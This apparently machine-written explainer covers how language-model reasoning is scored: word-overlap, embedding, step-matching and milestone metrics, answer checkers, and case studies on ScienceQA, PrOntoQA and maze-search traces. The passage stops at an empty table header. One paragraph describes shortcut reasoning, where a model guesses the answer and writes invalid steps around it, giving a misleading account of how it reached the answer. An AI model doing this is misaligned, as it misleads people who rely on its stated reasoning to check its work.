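# When Correct Answers and Reference Reasoning Disagree: Scoring the Reasoning of Language Models

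## Two ways of scoring a model's reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue text it is given. When given a problem in arithmetic, medicine or engineering, most current models write out a series of steps and then state an answer. Researchers score this output in two main ways. Final-answer accuracy is the share of questions on which a grader judges the model's final answer correct, regardless of the steps. A reference-based score measures how closely the model's steps agree with an existing solution. The two scores often rank models differently, and the model with the most correct answers can rank low on the reference-based score.

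In their survey of the field, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) divide each case into a question, a series of steps and an answer. The steps a model writes out are its reasoning text, which may not include all the computation it did. The reference reasoning is the solution this text is compared with, which a person, a program or other models may have written. Most scoring methods also need the text split into steps, usually at sentence or line breaks. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that models format their solutions differently, so a "step" can be a larger unit for one model than for another.

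### One problem and four solutions

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI released GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school arithmetic problems, each with a written solution and a final answer. In one of the problems, slightly reworded here, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week, and 16 people share them equally. How many cookies does each person get?

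The table below has a condensed form of the GSM8K solution and four invented attempts.

| Solution | Text |
|---|---|
| Reference | She bakes 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies. That makes 8 × 12 = 96 cookies. Each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6 cookies. |
| Copy | The same three sentences. |
| Other route | One batch holds 2 × 12 = 24 cookies. One share is 24 ÷ 16 = 1.5. Four batches give 4 × 1.5 = 6 cookies. |
| Cancelling errors | She bakes 4 + 2 = 6 dozen cookies. That makes 6 × 12 = 72 cookies. Each person gets 72 ÷ 12 = 6 cookies. |
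| Late slip | She bakes 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies. That makes 8 × 12 = 96 cookies. Each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 5 cookies. |

The other route shares out one batch at a time, which is valid arithmetic. In the cancelling solution, the first line adds where it should multiply, which loses a quarter of the cookies. The last line divides among 12 people instead of 16, which raises each share by a third. These errors cancel because three quarters times four thirds is one, so the final answer is correct. Both lines are faulty steps, meaning steps that an expert or a formal check would find false or unsupported. A sound solution has a correct final answer and no faulty steps, and only the copy and the other route qualify.

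Final-answer accuracy gives full marks to everything except the late slip. It cannot separate the cancelling errors from the copy.

### Scores that compare words

The oldest reference-based scores count shared words. BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues designed in 2002 for machine translation, works with n-grams, runs of n consecutive words. Let pₙ be the share of the model's n-grams that also occur in the reference, where each n-gram of the reference can count only once. Then

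BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty for brevity. It equals 1 unless the model's text is shorter than the reference, in which case it equals e^(1 − r/c), where r and c are the numbers of words in the reference and the model's text.

Lin, in *ROUGE*, proposed a family of overlap scores for machine-written summaries. ROUGE-L, the member that appears most often in work on reasoning, uses the longest common subsequence (LCS): the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of m words and a model's text of n words,

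recall R = LCS ÷ m, precision P = LCS ÷ n, ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × R × P ÷ (R + β² × P)

The number β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. With β = 1, the two count equally. Lin's tests used a β so large that only recall counted.

Each of the five cookie texts has 20 words and numbers, not counting arithmetic signs, so precision and recall are equal when each solution is treated as a single sequence. The solution that takes the other route shares only six items with the reference in order ("2, 12, cookies, 16, 6, cookies"), for a ROUGE-L of 0.30. The one with cancelling errors shares 15 items and scores 0.75, and the one with the late slip differs in one digit and scores 0.95. BLEU gives the other route an even lower score of zero, because no run of three items matches the reference, which makes p₃ and therefore the whole product zero.

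### Scores that compare meanings

Word overlap fails on paraphrase, and Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give a neat example. With "people like foreign cars" as the reference, BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". Their remedy is to compare embeddings, lists of numbers by which a neural network represents a piece of text, so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity. For two vectors u and v it is

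cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

which equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

BERTScore applies the cosine to single tokens (words or parts of words), each with a vector that depends on its context. For a reference with tokens xᵢ and a model's text with tokens yⱼ,

recall = the average over i of maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

precision = the average over j of maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

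and the final score is F1, the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

*Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) trained a network to produce one vector for a whole sentence. This makes large comparisons much faster. Finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences took about five seconds, compared with about 65 hours for a network that must read every pair together. Many step-level scores, including the ROSCOE suite, build on sentence vectors. But these vectors can be less accurate when a comparison depends on reasoning. The paper also tested them on pairs of arguments from online debates, where two arguments count as similar only if they make the same claim for the same reason. On a debate topic absent from training, the vectors scored about seven points lower in rank correlation than the network that reads both texts at once.

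Arithmetic is probably a bad case too. "Each person gets 72 ÷ 12 = 6 cookies" differs from the reference's last line in only two numbers, so an encoder trained on general similarity would probably place the two sentences close together.

### Scores that match steps and values

Step matching pairs whole steps and counts the pairs. Step precision is the share of the model's steps that match some reference step. Step recall is the share of the reference steps that some step of the model matches. If each step can belong to only one pair, then

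step precision = matched pairs ÷ steps in the model's solution

step recall = matched pairs ÷ steps in the reference

and F1 combines them as before. Had the copy left out its middle sentence, its precision would still be 1, its recall would be 2/3, and its F1 would be 0.8.

The score then depends on what counts as a match. *Beyond Final Answers* (Barrios and Jin, 2026) introduces CRYSTAL, a benchmark of questions about images, and pairs steps one to one when the cosine of their sentence vectors is at least 0.35. Others use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. *DRT* (2026) instructs its judge to count a reference step as matched if the solution reproduces its logical move or its intermediate result, even if the model words it differently or merges or splits steps. Under one-to-one pairing, by contrast, a model that combines two reference steps by writing 4 ×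 2 × 12 = 96 on one line gets credit for only one. *RusFinChain* (2026), a benchmark of financial problems in Russian, attaches an intermediate result to every step, so the comparison can use the number as well as the wording.

For the cookie problem, a strict rule is easy to apply by hand: two steps match if they find the same quantity and get the same value. The solution by the other route finds cookies per batch and cookies per person per batch, neither of which is in the reference, so it matches only on the final 6 and scores 1/3 on both precision and recall. The solution with cancelling errors gets the number of dozens and the total wrong, so it also matches only on the final 6 and gets the same scores, even though its derivation is invalid and the other is valid. The solution with the late slip scores higher than both, at 2/3, despite its wrong answer. Under the cosine rule, the solution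 with cancelling errors would very likely score higher, since each of its sentences nearly repeats one in the reference. Step precision therefore means little without knowing which matching rule was used.

A sparser method ignores the wording altogether and looks for milestones, the intermediate values in the reference reasoning:

milestone score = milestones that appear in the solution ÷ milestones in the reference

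The cookie problem has two such numbers, 8 and 96. The copy and the late slip contain both, and the other two solutions contain neither. A solution that takes a different route may still contain one of them. For example, a solution that worked out 24 cookies a batch and multiplied by four would contain 96.

| Solution | Final answer | ROUGE-L | Step precision | Step recall | Milestones | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
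| Copy | right | 1.00 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 2 of 2 | yes |
| Other route | right | 0.30 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 of 2 | yes |
| Cancelling errors | right | 0.75 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 of 2 | no |
| Late slip | wrong | 0.95 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 of 2 | no |

None of the score columns matches the last column. More references would help solutions that take the other route, but only if someone had thought to include that route. *Evaluating MLLMs with Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark* (2025), which asks questions about several images, has three reference solutions per question and uses the best match. It calls its score "precision" but divides by the number of reference steps, which is usually called step recall, so comparing published figures requires checking the denominator.

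### How graders mark final answers

Scoring final-answer accuracy also involves a comparison, but a shorter one. A grader finds the answer in the model's text, puts it into a standard form and compares it with an answer key. As is typical, Barrios and Jin use a numerical tolerance for numbers, exact agreement for categories and an LLM judge for free text.

A checker can accept a wrong response, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) define the terms in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies. When checkers made of hand-written rules err, they mostly produce false negatives. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers on mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but on average they accepted only 86% of the right answers,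 and 78% on the hardest set. They can reject an answer in degrees when the key is in radians, or "180 minutes" when the key is "3 hours". Huang and colleagues also found that the checkers wrongly rejected more answers from stronger models, which is a problem for anyone ranking models.

Some of these failures are trivial. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote known correct answers without changing their mathematical meaning and ran them through four checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of one common checker's failures, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause a rejection. Another checker allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it accepted answers that were off by one whenever the true answer was 10,000 or more.

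LLM judges handle unusual formats better but tend to be lenient. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison on 500 competition problems in which an LLM judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. But they also cite a learned grader that accepted only 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones.

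The answer key can also be wrong, or the question can make no sense. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems had serious errors. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) inspected the questions that at least one leading model had failed and put the figure at about 5%. That error rate is as large as the differences we want to measure between models that score in the high nineties.

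### What counts as a disagreement

On any one question, an answer is right or wrong and a match is high or low, which gives four combinations.

| | High match | Low match |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | The copy, or the reference's route in other words | The other route; the cancelling errors; an answer with hardly any steps |
| Wrong answer | The late slip; a right answer that the grader rejected | A failed attempt along different lines |

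The top right cell causes the most trouble because it contains both sound and unsound solutions. In an unsound example from Barrios and Jin, a model correctly picked the smallest of three game consoles but described that console as larger than the others. The solution's step F1 was 0.15. The low score fits the bad reasoning, but it reflects how little of the text matched the reference, so a brief, sensible explanation could have scored just as low. The choice of score also affects which cell a solution falls in. By ROUGE-L, the solution with the cancelling errors belongs in the top left.

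People use "disagreement" for three different things, and only two of them are evidence of anything. The third is a gap between two numbers on different scales. If a model gets 58% of answers right, we can't conclude anything by comparing that number with its step F1, whether the F1 is 0.61 or 0.31. A looser matching threshold raises every model's F1 without changing the models. Rescaling BERTScore has a similar effect. Its raw values fall in a narrow band, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version, (score − b) ÷ (1 − b), where b is the average score of randomly paired sentences. If b were 0.85, a raw 0.90 would become 0.33. The text and the ranking of systems would stay the same, but the score would go from 32 points above an accuracy of 58% to 25 points below it.

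A rank reversal occurs when two scores put a pair of models in opposite order. Rescaling of that kind cannot remove it, though a different matching rule may. Barrios and Jin's results contain one between two sizes of the same model. Qwen3-VL-8B answered more questions correctly than the larger Qwen3-VL-32B (57.66% against 49.22%) but had a lower step F1 (0.659 against 0.718). With 6,372 questions, chance variation in each accuracy figure is well under one percentage point, so luck does not explain the difference in accuracy.

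In the remaining sense, the two scores conflict on a single question: the answer is right but the reasoning matches the reference poorly, or the answer is wrong but the reasoning matches closely. Such conflicts can be common without reversing any ranks, if every model uses reasoning that differs from the reference about equally often. They are the only kind of disagreement that a person can settle by reading the solution.

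### Matching, being correct, and what the model computed

Reading a solution settles whether its steps are correct, but correct steps may not match the reference if the solution takes another valid route. Steps can also match the reference and be wrong, because reference reasoning can contain errors. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) describes a check for logic problems that translates each human-written step into formal logic and tests whether it follows from the premises or earlier steps its writer cited. A solution can reach the right conclusion and still contain steps that fail this test. Some failures may come from the translation or an incomplete citation, so the check also tests failed steps against the full set of premises. If a reference step does have a logical gap, a model that matches the reference perfectly will have the same gap.

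A correct answer also does not guarantee correct steps. Cobbe and colleagues noted in 2021 that some solutions reach the correct answer by flawed reasoning. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a much larger problem on olympiad-level mathematics, where 51.8% of the solutions with correct answers contained an error in the steps.

Neither score measures whether the text describes the computation that produced the answer. Lee and Hockenmaier discuss shortcut reasoning, in which a model guesses the answer directly from the question and writes invalid steps around it. The cancelling errors could have arisen this way, if the model already had the 6 before it wrote the division by 12. The model could have written the copy from memory of a published solution. We cannot tell from the text alone, and comparing it with a reference does not help.

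The word "faithfulness" obscures these distinctions because it has several meanings. Lee and Hockenmaier found it used both for consistency with the question and earlier steps and for accurate representation of the model's internal process. *SciVQR* (2026), a benchmark of science questions with images, uses it for similarity to the reference. Its LLM judge gives 9 or 10 out of 10 for "faithfulness" when the steps almost entirely mirror the reference. On that scale, the solution with the late slip would score very well and the one that took the other route would fail.

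## ScienceQA: the explanations people preferred matched the reference less

When two scores disagree about a model's reasoning, having people read the text can help show which is right. In an early, clear example, *Learn to Explain* (Lu, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) scored two language models by final-answer accuracy, overlap with reference explanations and human ratings. People preferred the explanations from the model whose ROUGE-L was less than half the other's. Newer models have long since overtaken both, but the gap in overlap was large enough that its causes are easy to trace.

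### The questions and the two systems

Lu and colleagues built the ScienceQA benchmark from the material of IXL Learning, an online learning platform for schools. It has 21,208 multiple-choice questions in natural science, social science and language, and about half include an image. Most questions have reference reasoning in two parts, a lecture and an explanation. The lecture gives the background for a whole class of problems and averages 125 words. The explanation gives the reasons for the particular answer and averages 48 words.

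One question asks what bleaching clothes and a piece of apple turning brown have in common. GPT-3, a large model from OpenAI, correctly chose the option that both are chemical changes. It then defined a physical change and explained that bleach alters the chemical structure of the fabric and that something similar happens in the apple.

Both systems were designed to write the letter of the chosen option first, then the lecture, then the explanation. Because these models write from left to right, the explanation could not have helped them reach the answer and was instead a justification of an answer already given. Lu and colleagues also tried putting the answer later with GPT-3 on 1,000 questions, and accuracy fell from 73.6% to between 51.5% and 60.6%, depending on what came before the answer. They attributed the drop mainly to outputs that stopped early or ran out of space before reaching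 an answer, so it is poor evidence that reasoning first does harm.

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned UnifiedQA, a small question-answering model, by training it further on the benchmark's 12,726 training questions to reproduce their answers, lectures and explanations. They left GPT-3 unchanged and put two worked examples in its prompt. Neither model could process images, so a captioning program supplied a short description of each image.

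### What the scores and the raters found

Lu and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3, one that wrote a lecture and an explanation, like UnifiedQA, and one that wrote only an explanation. The similarity score in the table is the cosine between sentence vectors, and the last column shows the share of explanations that raters found relevant, correct and complete.

| System | Accuracy | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Similarity | Relevant, correct and complete |
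|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, fine-tuned | 74.11% | 0.370 | 0.714 | 0.811 | 56.9% |
| GPT-3, lecture and explanation | 75.17% | 0.052 | 0.323 | 0.595 | 65.2% |
| GPT-3, explanation only | 74.61% | 0.048 | 0.351 | 0.561 | 52.5% |

In the first two rows, the system with the higher accuracy has the lower score on every overlap measure, but the difference in accuracy is weak evidence that one system is better. The gap of 1.06 points is about 45 of the 4,241 test questions. If the two models' errors were independent, two equally accurate systems would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The choice of examples in GPT-3's prompt matters on a similar scale. Its accuracy dropped to 74.58% when Lu and colleagues picked examples from the same category as the test question. It is safer to treat the two systems as equally accurate.

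The human ratings separate them better. Three crowd workers judged each explanation, and the majority vote decided the rating. They rated GPT-3's explanations higher on relevance (88.5% against 80.4%) and completeness (84.5% against 76.1%), but only about two points higher on correctness (78.8% against 76.6%). So people preferred GPT-3's explanations mostly for staying on the question and explaining the answer fully.

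The workers who gave these ratings were not science teachers. "Correct" covered the answer as well as the explanation, and they marked 78.8% of GPT-3's outputs correct, although only 75.17% of its answers on the test set were right. Unless the rated sample was easier than the test set, they must have marked some outputs with wrong answers as correct. The 65.2% rated "relevant, correct and complete" therefore probably overstates how many of GPT-3's explanations an expert would accept.

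### The advantage of having trained on the references

UnifiedQA's overlap was high because it had trained on thousands of reference lectures and explanations by the same publisher, in the same style, while GPT-3 had seen only two.

The benchmark's make-up adds to this advantage. The 17,798 questions with a lecture share 261 lectures, or about one for every 68 questions. Lu and colleagues split the questions at random, so nearly every lecture in the test set must also occur in the training set. When a question has both a lecture and an explanation, the lecture makes up nearly three quarters of the reference text. A model could therefore score well on ROUGE-L by recognising the type of question and reciting the matching lecture, even if its explanation of the particular question was wrong.

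The BLEU scores suggest that UnifiedQA did much of this. BLEU-1 counts only matching single words, while BLEU-4 also counts matching runs of up to four words. UnifiedQA's score dropped only about 7% from BLEU-1 to BLEU-4 (0.397 to 0.370), whereas GPT-3's dropped by almost three quarters (0.192 to 0.052). Longer runs match about as often as single words only if the text repeats the reference nearly word for word.

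Training on the references also made UnifiedQA four points more accurate than the same model trained on answers alone, which got 70.12%. That gain is small compared with the difference in overlap, and UnifiedQA was still no more accurate than GPT-3.

Comparing two versions of GPT-3 suggests that training does not explain the whole disagreement, because neither had trained on the references. Adding the lecture raised the human rating from 52.5% to 65.2% and lowered ROUGE-L from 0.351 to 0.323. This comparison is cleaner than the one with UnifiedQA, but I would not conclude much from a drop of 0.028 in ROUGE-L, especially since BLEU-4 and the similarity score rose while BLEU-1 fell. Raters who are asked whether an explanation is complete will also tend to favour one with more background.

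A year later, *DDCoT* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reported a more extreme result on the same benchmark. It compared its own prompting method, also called DDCoT, which does not use the reference explanations, with MM-CoT, a model of UnifiedQA's size that was trained on them. In DDCoT, a large language model breaks the question into smaller ones and answers "uncertain" to any that require seeing the picture. A separate vision model answers those, and the language model then writes the explanation, with instructions not to assume that the vision model's answers are correct.

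| System | Trained on the references | ROUGE-L | Rated correct | Rated complete | Rated coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-CoT | yes | 0.970 | 67.99% | 64.81% | 57.94% |
| GPT-3 | no | 0.249 | 75.99% | 65.54% | 61.64% |
| DDCoT | no | 0.287 | 86.38% | 85.71% | 84.33% |

MM-CoT, whose explanations overlapped almost perfectly with the reference, had the lowest human ratings. Zheng and colleagues were testing their own method, DDCoT, so the size of its lead calls for some caution. But they had no such stake in GPT-3, which people also rated above MM-CoT on all five qualities.

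Raters judged the explanations incorrect a third of the time, which is strange given how close the text was to the reference. The few words that differ may be the ones that matter, as with the wrong digit in the late slip of the cookie problem. Or the raters may not have liked the references much. A stock lecture followed by a formulaic explanation may be accurate without reading as a coherent argument, and a model that imitates it will have the same fault. Ratings of the reference explanations themselves would distinguish these two possibilities. If the raters disliked the references, even an explanation that matched one perfectly would not be rated highly.

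Zheng and colleagues also found that MM-CoT's accuracy on a subject depended heavily on whether its training data included that subject. It answered 87.52% of the natural science questions correctly when trained on all subjects, but only 50.98% when trained on just social science and language. Measuring overlap on familiar subjects would not reveal this drop.

### Showing the model the reference

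Putting the reference in the prompt is a simpler way to expose a model to it than training, and lets us compare the same model with and without it. Dreyer, Kolos and Matiash (2025), in *Scientific Reasoning*, did this with six models that could process images, all since superseded. They used ScienceQA's validation questions and gave each model the question alone or with the lecture, the reference explanation (which they call the "solution") or both. Their overall similarity score is the average of BLEU-1, BLEU-4, ROUGE-L, the cosine of sentence vectors and METEOR, an overlap score that can also give credit for synonyms and word stems.

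| Model | Similarity, plain question | Similarity, solution shown | BLEU-4, plain question | BLEU-4, solution shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 23.51 | 27.24 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4 | 22.09 | 27.29 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 21.68 | 30.37 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 21.59 | 36.55 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Pixtral 12B | 19.11 | 32.29 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 17.16 | 25.32 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

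On the plain questions, accuracy and similarity again ranked the models differently. The two Gemini models had the highest accuracy, averaging about eight points above the two GPT models, while GPT-4o mini had the highest similarity. Both leads are uncertain. In each experiment, Dreyer and colleagues could not map about 500 answers, for more than a tenth of the questions, to any of the options, so part of the accuracy gap may reflect how well the models followed the requested format.

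GPT-4o mini's lead over Gemini 1.5 Flash in similarity comes almost entirely from BLEU-1 (0.14 against 0.04). Both models had a ROUGE-L of 0.28, and Gemini had a slightly higher cosine similarity. Gemini's BLEU-1 is probably so far below its ROUGE-L because its explanations were much shorter than the reference and the brevity penalty removed most of its score. If so, the reversal is partly due to length.

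Showing the models the solution changed their ranking. Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 21.59 to 36.55 and from fourth place to first, while GPT-4o mini fell from first to fifth. The BLEU-4 scores show that Gemini began to repeat the solution's phrases, while GPT-4o mini kept using other words. Gemini's rise isn't evidence that it had become the better reasoner, since neither model's weights had changed and the explanation was there to be copied.

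Including the reference explanation in the prompt also raises accuracy. In 2022, Lu and colleagues found that GPT-3 answered about 94% of questions correctly with it, compared with 75% without it. The lecture alone did not raise accuracy (73.59%). A reference explanation practically gives the answer away, so neither score measures much reasoning when the prompt includes one.

Dreyer and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on either the original explanations or explanations that Gemini had written for the same questions. The models trained on the originals consistently scored higher on similarity to the originals. A preference for familiar style in the score would explain this, but Gemini's explanations also contained vague and invented material, so quality may have played a part. None of the small models could produce valid answers, and some of their explanations shrank to almost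 empty strings. For one of the two, Qwen, fine-tuning on the originals even lowered similarity.

Dreyer and colleagues used the ScienceQA team's evaluation scripts, and discovered while writing up that the software package in those scripts does not compute ROUGE as Lin defined it. The 2022 figures may well have the same fault. This cannot explain the main result, because UnifiedQA also scores far higher than GPT-3 on BLEU and cosine similarity, but it is another reason to ignore small differences in ROUGE-L and to avoid comparing these values with ones from other software.

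### A similar claim about GPT-3.5

If exposure to the references causes much of the disagreement, overlap and accuracy should agree better among models with equal exposure. *Semantic Self-Consistency* (Knappe, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides a rough test. GPT-3.5, which was generally more accurate than the small models Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, has higher BLEU scores than both on all three of the paper's benchmarks. An appendix reports that GPT-3.5 trailed both on ROUGE, but it supports this with a chart that gives no ROUGE values, and the table it refers to contains the BLEU scores.

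The table below shows their BLEU scores alongside their accuracies, which come from a majority vote over several sampled solutions. AQuA-RAT and SVAMP contain math word problems, and StrategyQA contains questions that require several unstated facts to answer.

| Model | AQuA-RAT: accuracy, BLEU | SVAMP: accuracy, BLEU | StrategyQA: accuracy, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83.07%, 0.358 | 89.80%, 0.547 | 79.18%, 0.327 |
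| GPT-3.5 | 59.40%, 0.342 | 79.80%, 0.440 | 66.81%, 0.289 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.28%, 0.185 | 73.33%, 0.300 | 63.32%, 0.141 |
| Mistral 7B | 25.60%, 0.031 | 68.50%, 0.152 | 67.98%, 0.227 |
| Llama 2 7B | 24.80%, 0.045 | 46.50%, 0.213 | 48.91%, 0.075 |

Five models make ten pairs, and on each benchmark accuracy and BLEU rank the two models in the same order for nine of the ten. Knappe and colleagues write that they found no correlation between accuracy and BLEU, but their table compares BLEU with the accuracy gained from their voting method, not with accuracy itself. The ROUGE result could still be right, since ROUGE-L and BLEU treat length and word order differently. Without the ROUGE values, there is too little evidence to count it as a second case of the ScienceQA pattern.

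All five models worked from example solutions in the prompt, and Knappe and colleagues did not fine-tune any of them on the benchmarks. The original training data for some models may have included the public solutions, so this is not a controlled experiment. The comparison does fit the ScienceQA evidence, in which the largest reversals involve a model that had trained on the references or had them in its prompt. Overlap partly measures that exposure. Although a high ROUGE-L is therefore good evidence that a fine-tuned model learned to write like the reference, it is weak evidence that the model's explanations are better than those of a model that never saw one.

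A reference explanation can still be useful to a grader as a source of facts. *Routing by Reasoning Need*, a 2026 paper on models that handle images and text, uses reference explanations this way on ScienceQA questions. Its LLM judge receives the reference explanation, the question, the options and the model's output. The judge gives up to ten points for claims that this material supports, and up to ten more for how well the model's explanation supports the predicted answer. A paraphrase need not lose points under these rules. But the judge cannot see the image, so it may reject a true observation that the reference omits. A coherent defence of a wrong answer can also earn full marks on the second scale.

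## Logic puzzles and mazes: steps checked against a formal reference

Much of the disagreement on ScienceQA came from wording, because overlap scores were higher when a model wrote like the reference. In some artificial tasks, a program can translate every step into symbols and check it, so wording doesn't affect the score. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic questions built for this kind of checking. The paper found that final-answer accuracy still agreed poorly with the strictest comparison between a model's proof and the reference proof.

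### A question from an invented world

To make a question, a program generates a small world, a chain of categories, some with properties. Many worlds use nonsense names such as "wumpus" so that a model cannot answer from general knowledge. The program then places a named individual in one category and moves up the chain for a set number of hops. Each hop applies modus ponens. For example, if every wumpus is a zumpus and Max is a wumpus, then Max is a zumpus. A simple grammar then turns the world and the proof into English. The table shows an invented three-hop example in the same style.

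| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| World | Every wumpus is a zumpus. Every zumpus is a rompus. Every zumpus is feisty. Every rompus is not kind. Every jompus is kind. |
| Question | Max is a wumpus. True or false: Max is kind. |
| Reference proof | Max is a wumpus. Every wumpus is a zumpus. Max is a zumpus. Every zumpus is a rompus. Max is a rompus. Every rompus is not kind. Max is not kind. |
| Label | False |

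Without the sentence about jompuses, kindness would appear only once, in "every rompus is not kind", and a model could answer "false" without following the chain. When Saparov and He left out distractor sentences like this one, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on human feedback, got almost all the labels right.

### Strict and permissive measures of a proof

A second program parses each sentence of the model's text back into a logical formula and checks whether it follows from the world and the earlier sentences. A step is atomic if it takes exactly one application of a rule. Going straight from "Max is a wumpus" to "Max is a rompus" is valid but not atomic. Restating a sentence from the world also counts as a step, so leaving out "every wumpus is a zumpus" makes the next step non-atomic.

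Saparov and He call a valid step "broadly valid" if it needs a rule that the reference proofs never use, such as combining two general statements into "every wumpus is a rompus". They call a step "misleading" if it departs from the reference proof without helping to reach the conclusion, as "Max is feisty" does here.

A proof counts as correct if a path of acceptable steps leads from the premises to the conclusion. The four measures of proof accuracy differ in which steps they accept. "Strict" accepts only atomic steps that use the reference's own rules. To these, "skip" adds skipped steps, "broad" adds broadly valid steps, and "valid" adds both. All four attempts below end with the correct label, "False".

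| Attempt | Text before the label | Strict | Skip | Broad | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | The seven sentences above | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Skipped steps | Max is a wumpus. Max is a rompus. Every rompus is not kind. Max is not kind. | no | yes | no | yes |
| Combined rules | Max is a wumpus. Every wumpus is a rompus. Max is a rompus. Every rompus is not kind. Max is not kind. | no | no | yes | yes |
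| Lucky guess | Max is a wumpus. Every wumpus is a zumpus. Max is a zumpus. Every zumpus is feisty. Max is feisty. | no | no | no | no |

Every sentence in the attempt with skipped steps follows from the world. Under exact matching, its step precision would be 4/4 and its step recall 4/7. The strict measure gives it no credit, the same as the lucky guess.

Even the "valid" measure does not guarantee a sound solution, because it requires only one valid path to the conclusion and allows invalid sentences elsewhere in the text.

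### What 48 experiments showed

Saparov and He tested six models of the GPT-3 family, with eight worked examples in each prompt. They varied the number of hops (one, three or five), the order of the sentences and whether the world described was fictional, consistent with real life or contrary to it. This made 48 experiments of 400 questions each.

Final-answer accuracy ("label accuracy") correlated poorly with strict and broad proof accuracy. It correlated better with the "skip" measure and best with the most permissive one, "valid". Accepting the extra rule alone did little to improve the correlation, so most of the mismatch probably came from steps the models left out.

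A small share of non-atomic steps can make the strict measure reject many proofs. In the five-hop experiments with fictional worlds, only 2.4% of steps were non-atomic. But a five-hop reference proof has 11 sentences, and the strict measure rejects a proof with even one non-atomic step on the path. If non-atomic steps occurred independently, about 23% of 11-step proofs (1 − 0.976¹¹) would contain at least one. Saparov and He also found that in worlds that agreed with real life, the best model used background knowledge to skip hops, which a strict score would penalise.

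This counts against strict matching rather than the answers, because the checker has already established that the skipped step follows. When only the strict measure rejects a proof, the model has just written it in less detail than the reference. The rejection doesn't identify an error or give a new reason to doubt the answer.

Saparov and He went further and concluded that label accuracy is an appropriate measure of reasoning. The correlation supports this for comparing experiments, but not for trusting individual answers. Suppose a model proves a share p of the answers and guesses the rest by tossing a coin. Then

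label accuracy = p + (1 − p) ÷ 2

With p = 0.4, the model gets 70% of the labels right, and three in seven of those correct labels are guesses. Across experiments with different values of p, its label accuracy would still correlate perfectly with its proof accuracy. The distractors remove one shortcut, but a model that guesses will still be right half the time.

Some departures from the reference are harmful. When the best model failed to prove the conclusion, its first departure was most often a valid atomic step in the wrong direction, like "Max is feisty". Checking whether each step follows would not catch this. The grader also needs to know where the proof should go, which a reference provides.

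These models date from 2022, and the proofs use one rule and at most five hops. Each question has only one proof, so PrOntoQA tests the effect of writing that proof in more or less detail, but not the effect of taking a different route.

### Mazes and traces of a search

A path through a large maze is much harder to guess than a true-or-false label. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch to find such paths. The study later appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* under the same title, with the authors reordered (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2026). Each maze is a 30-by-30 grid in which some cells are walls, and the model must list the moves from a start cell to a goal cell. A program follows the moves to check that they reach the goal without hitting a wall.

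The reference reasoning is a log, or trace, of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells that it has explored. For each open cell n it computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the number still to go. The estimate is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A cell three moves from the start, with the goal four columns and two rows away, has f = 3 + 6 = 9. The algorithm repeatedly closes the open cell with the lowest f and opens its free neighbours, until it closes the goal. Each time it opens or closes a cell, it adds the cell's coordinates, g and h to the trace.

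Stechly and colleagues generated 50,000 training mazes with Wilson's algorithm and trained three models of about 380 million parameters each. One learned to write only the path, and another the correct A* trace followed by the path. For the third, they shuffled the traces among the mazes, so it learned to write a well-formed search of an unrelated maze and then the correct path through the maze it was given.

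Their checker replays a trace line by line on its own open and closed lists. It rejects a trace if, for example, a line is malformed, the trace opens a wall cell or the search never closes the goal. Any legal run of A* passes, even if its text differs from the reference. But a sensible search by another method would fail, so a trace can be invalid without containing a false statement about the maze.

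### Correct paths after invalid traces

The table shows the results on 1,000 test mazes of each type. The first three types have no loops. The other two are more open, like caves.

| Test mazes | Correct paths, no trace | Correct paths, correct traces | Share of those with an invalid trace | Correct paths, swapped traces |
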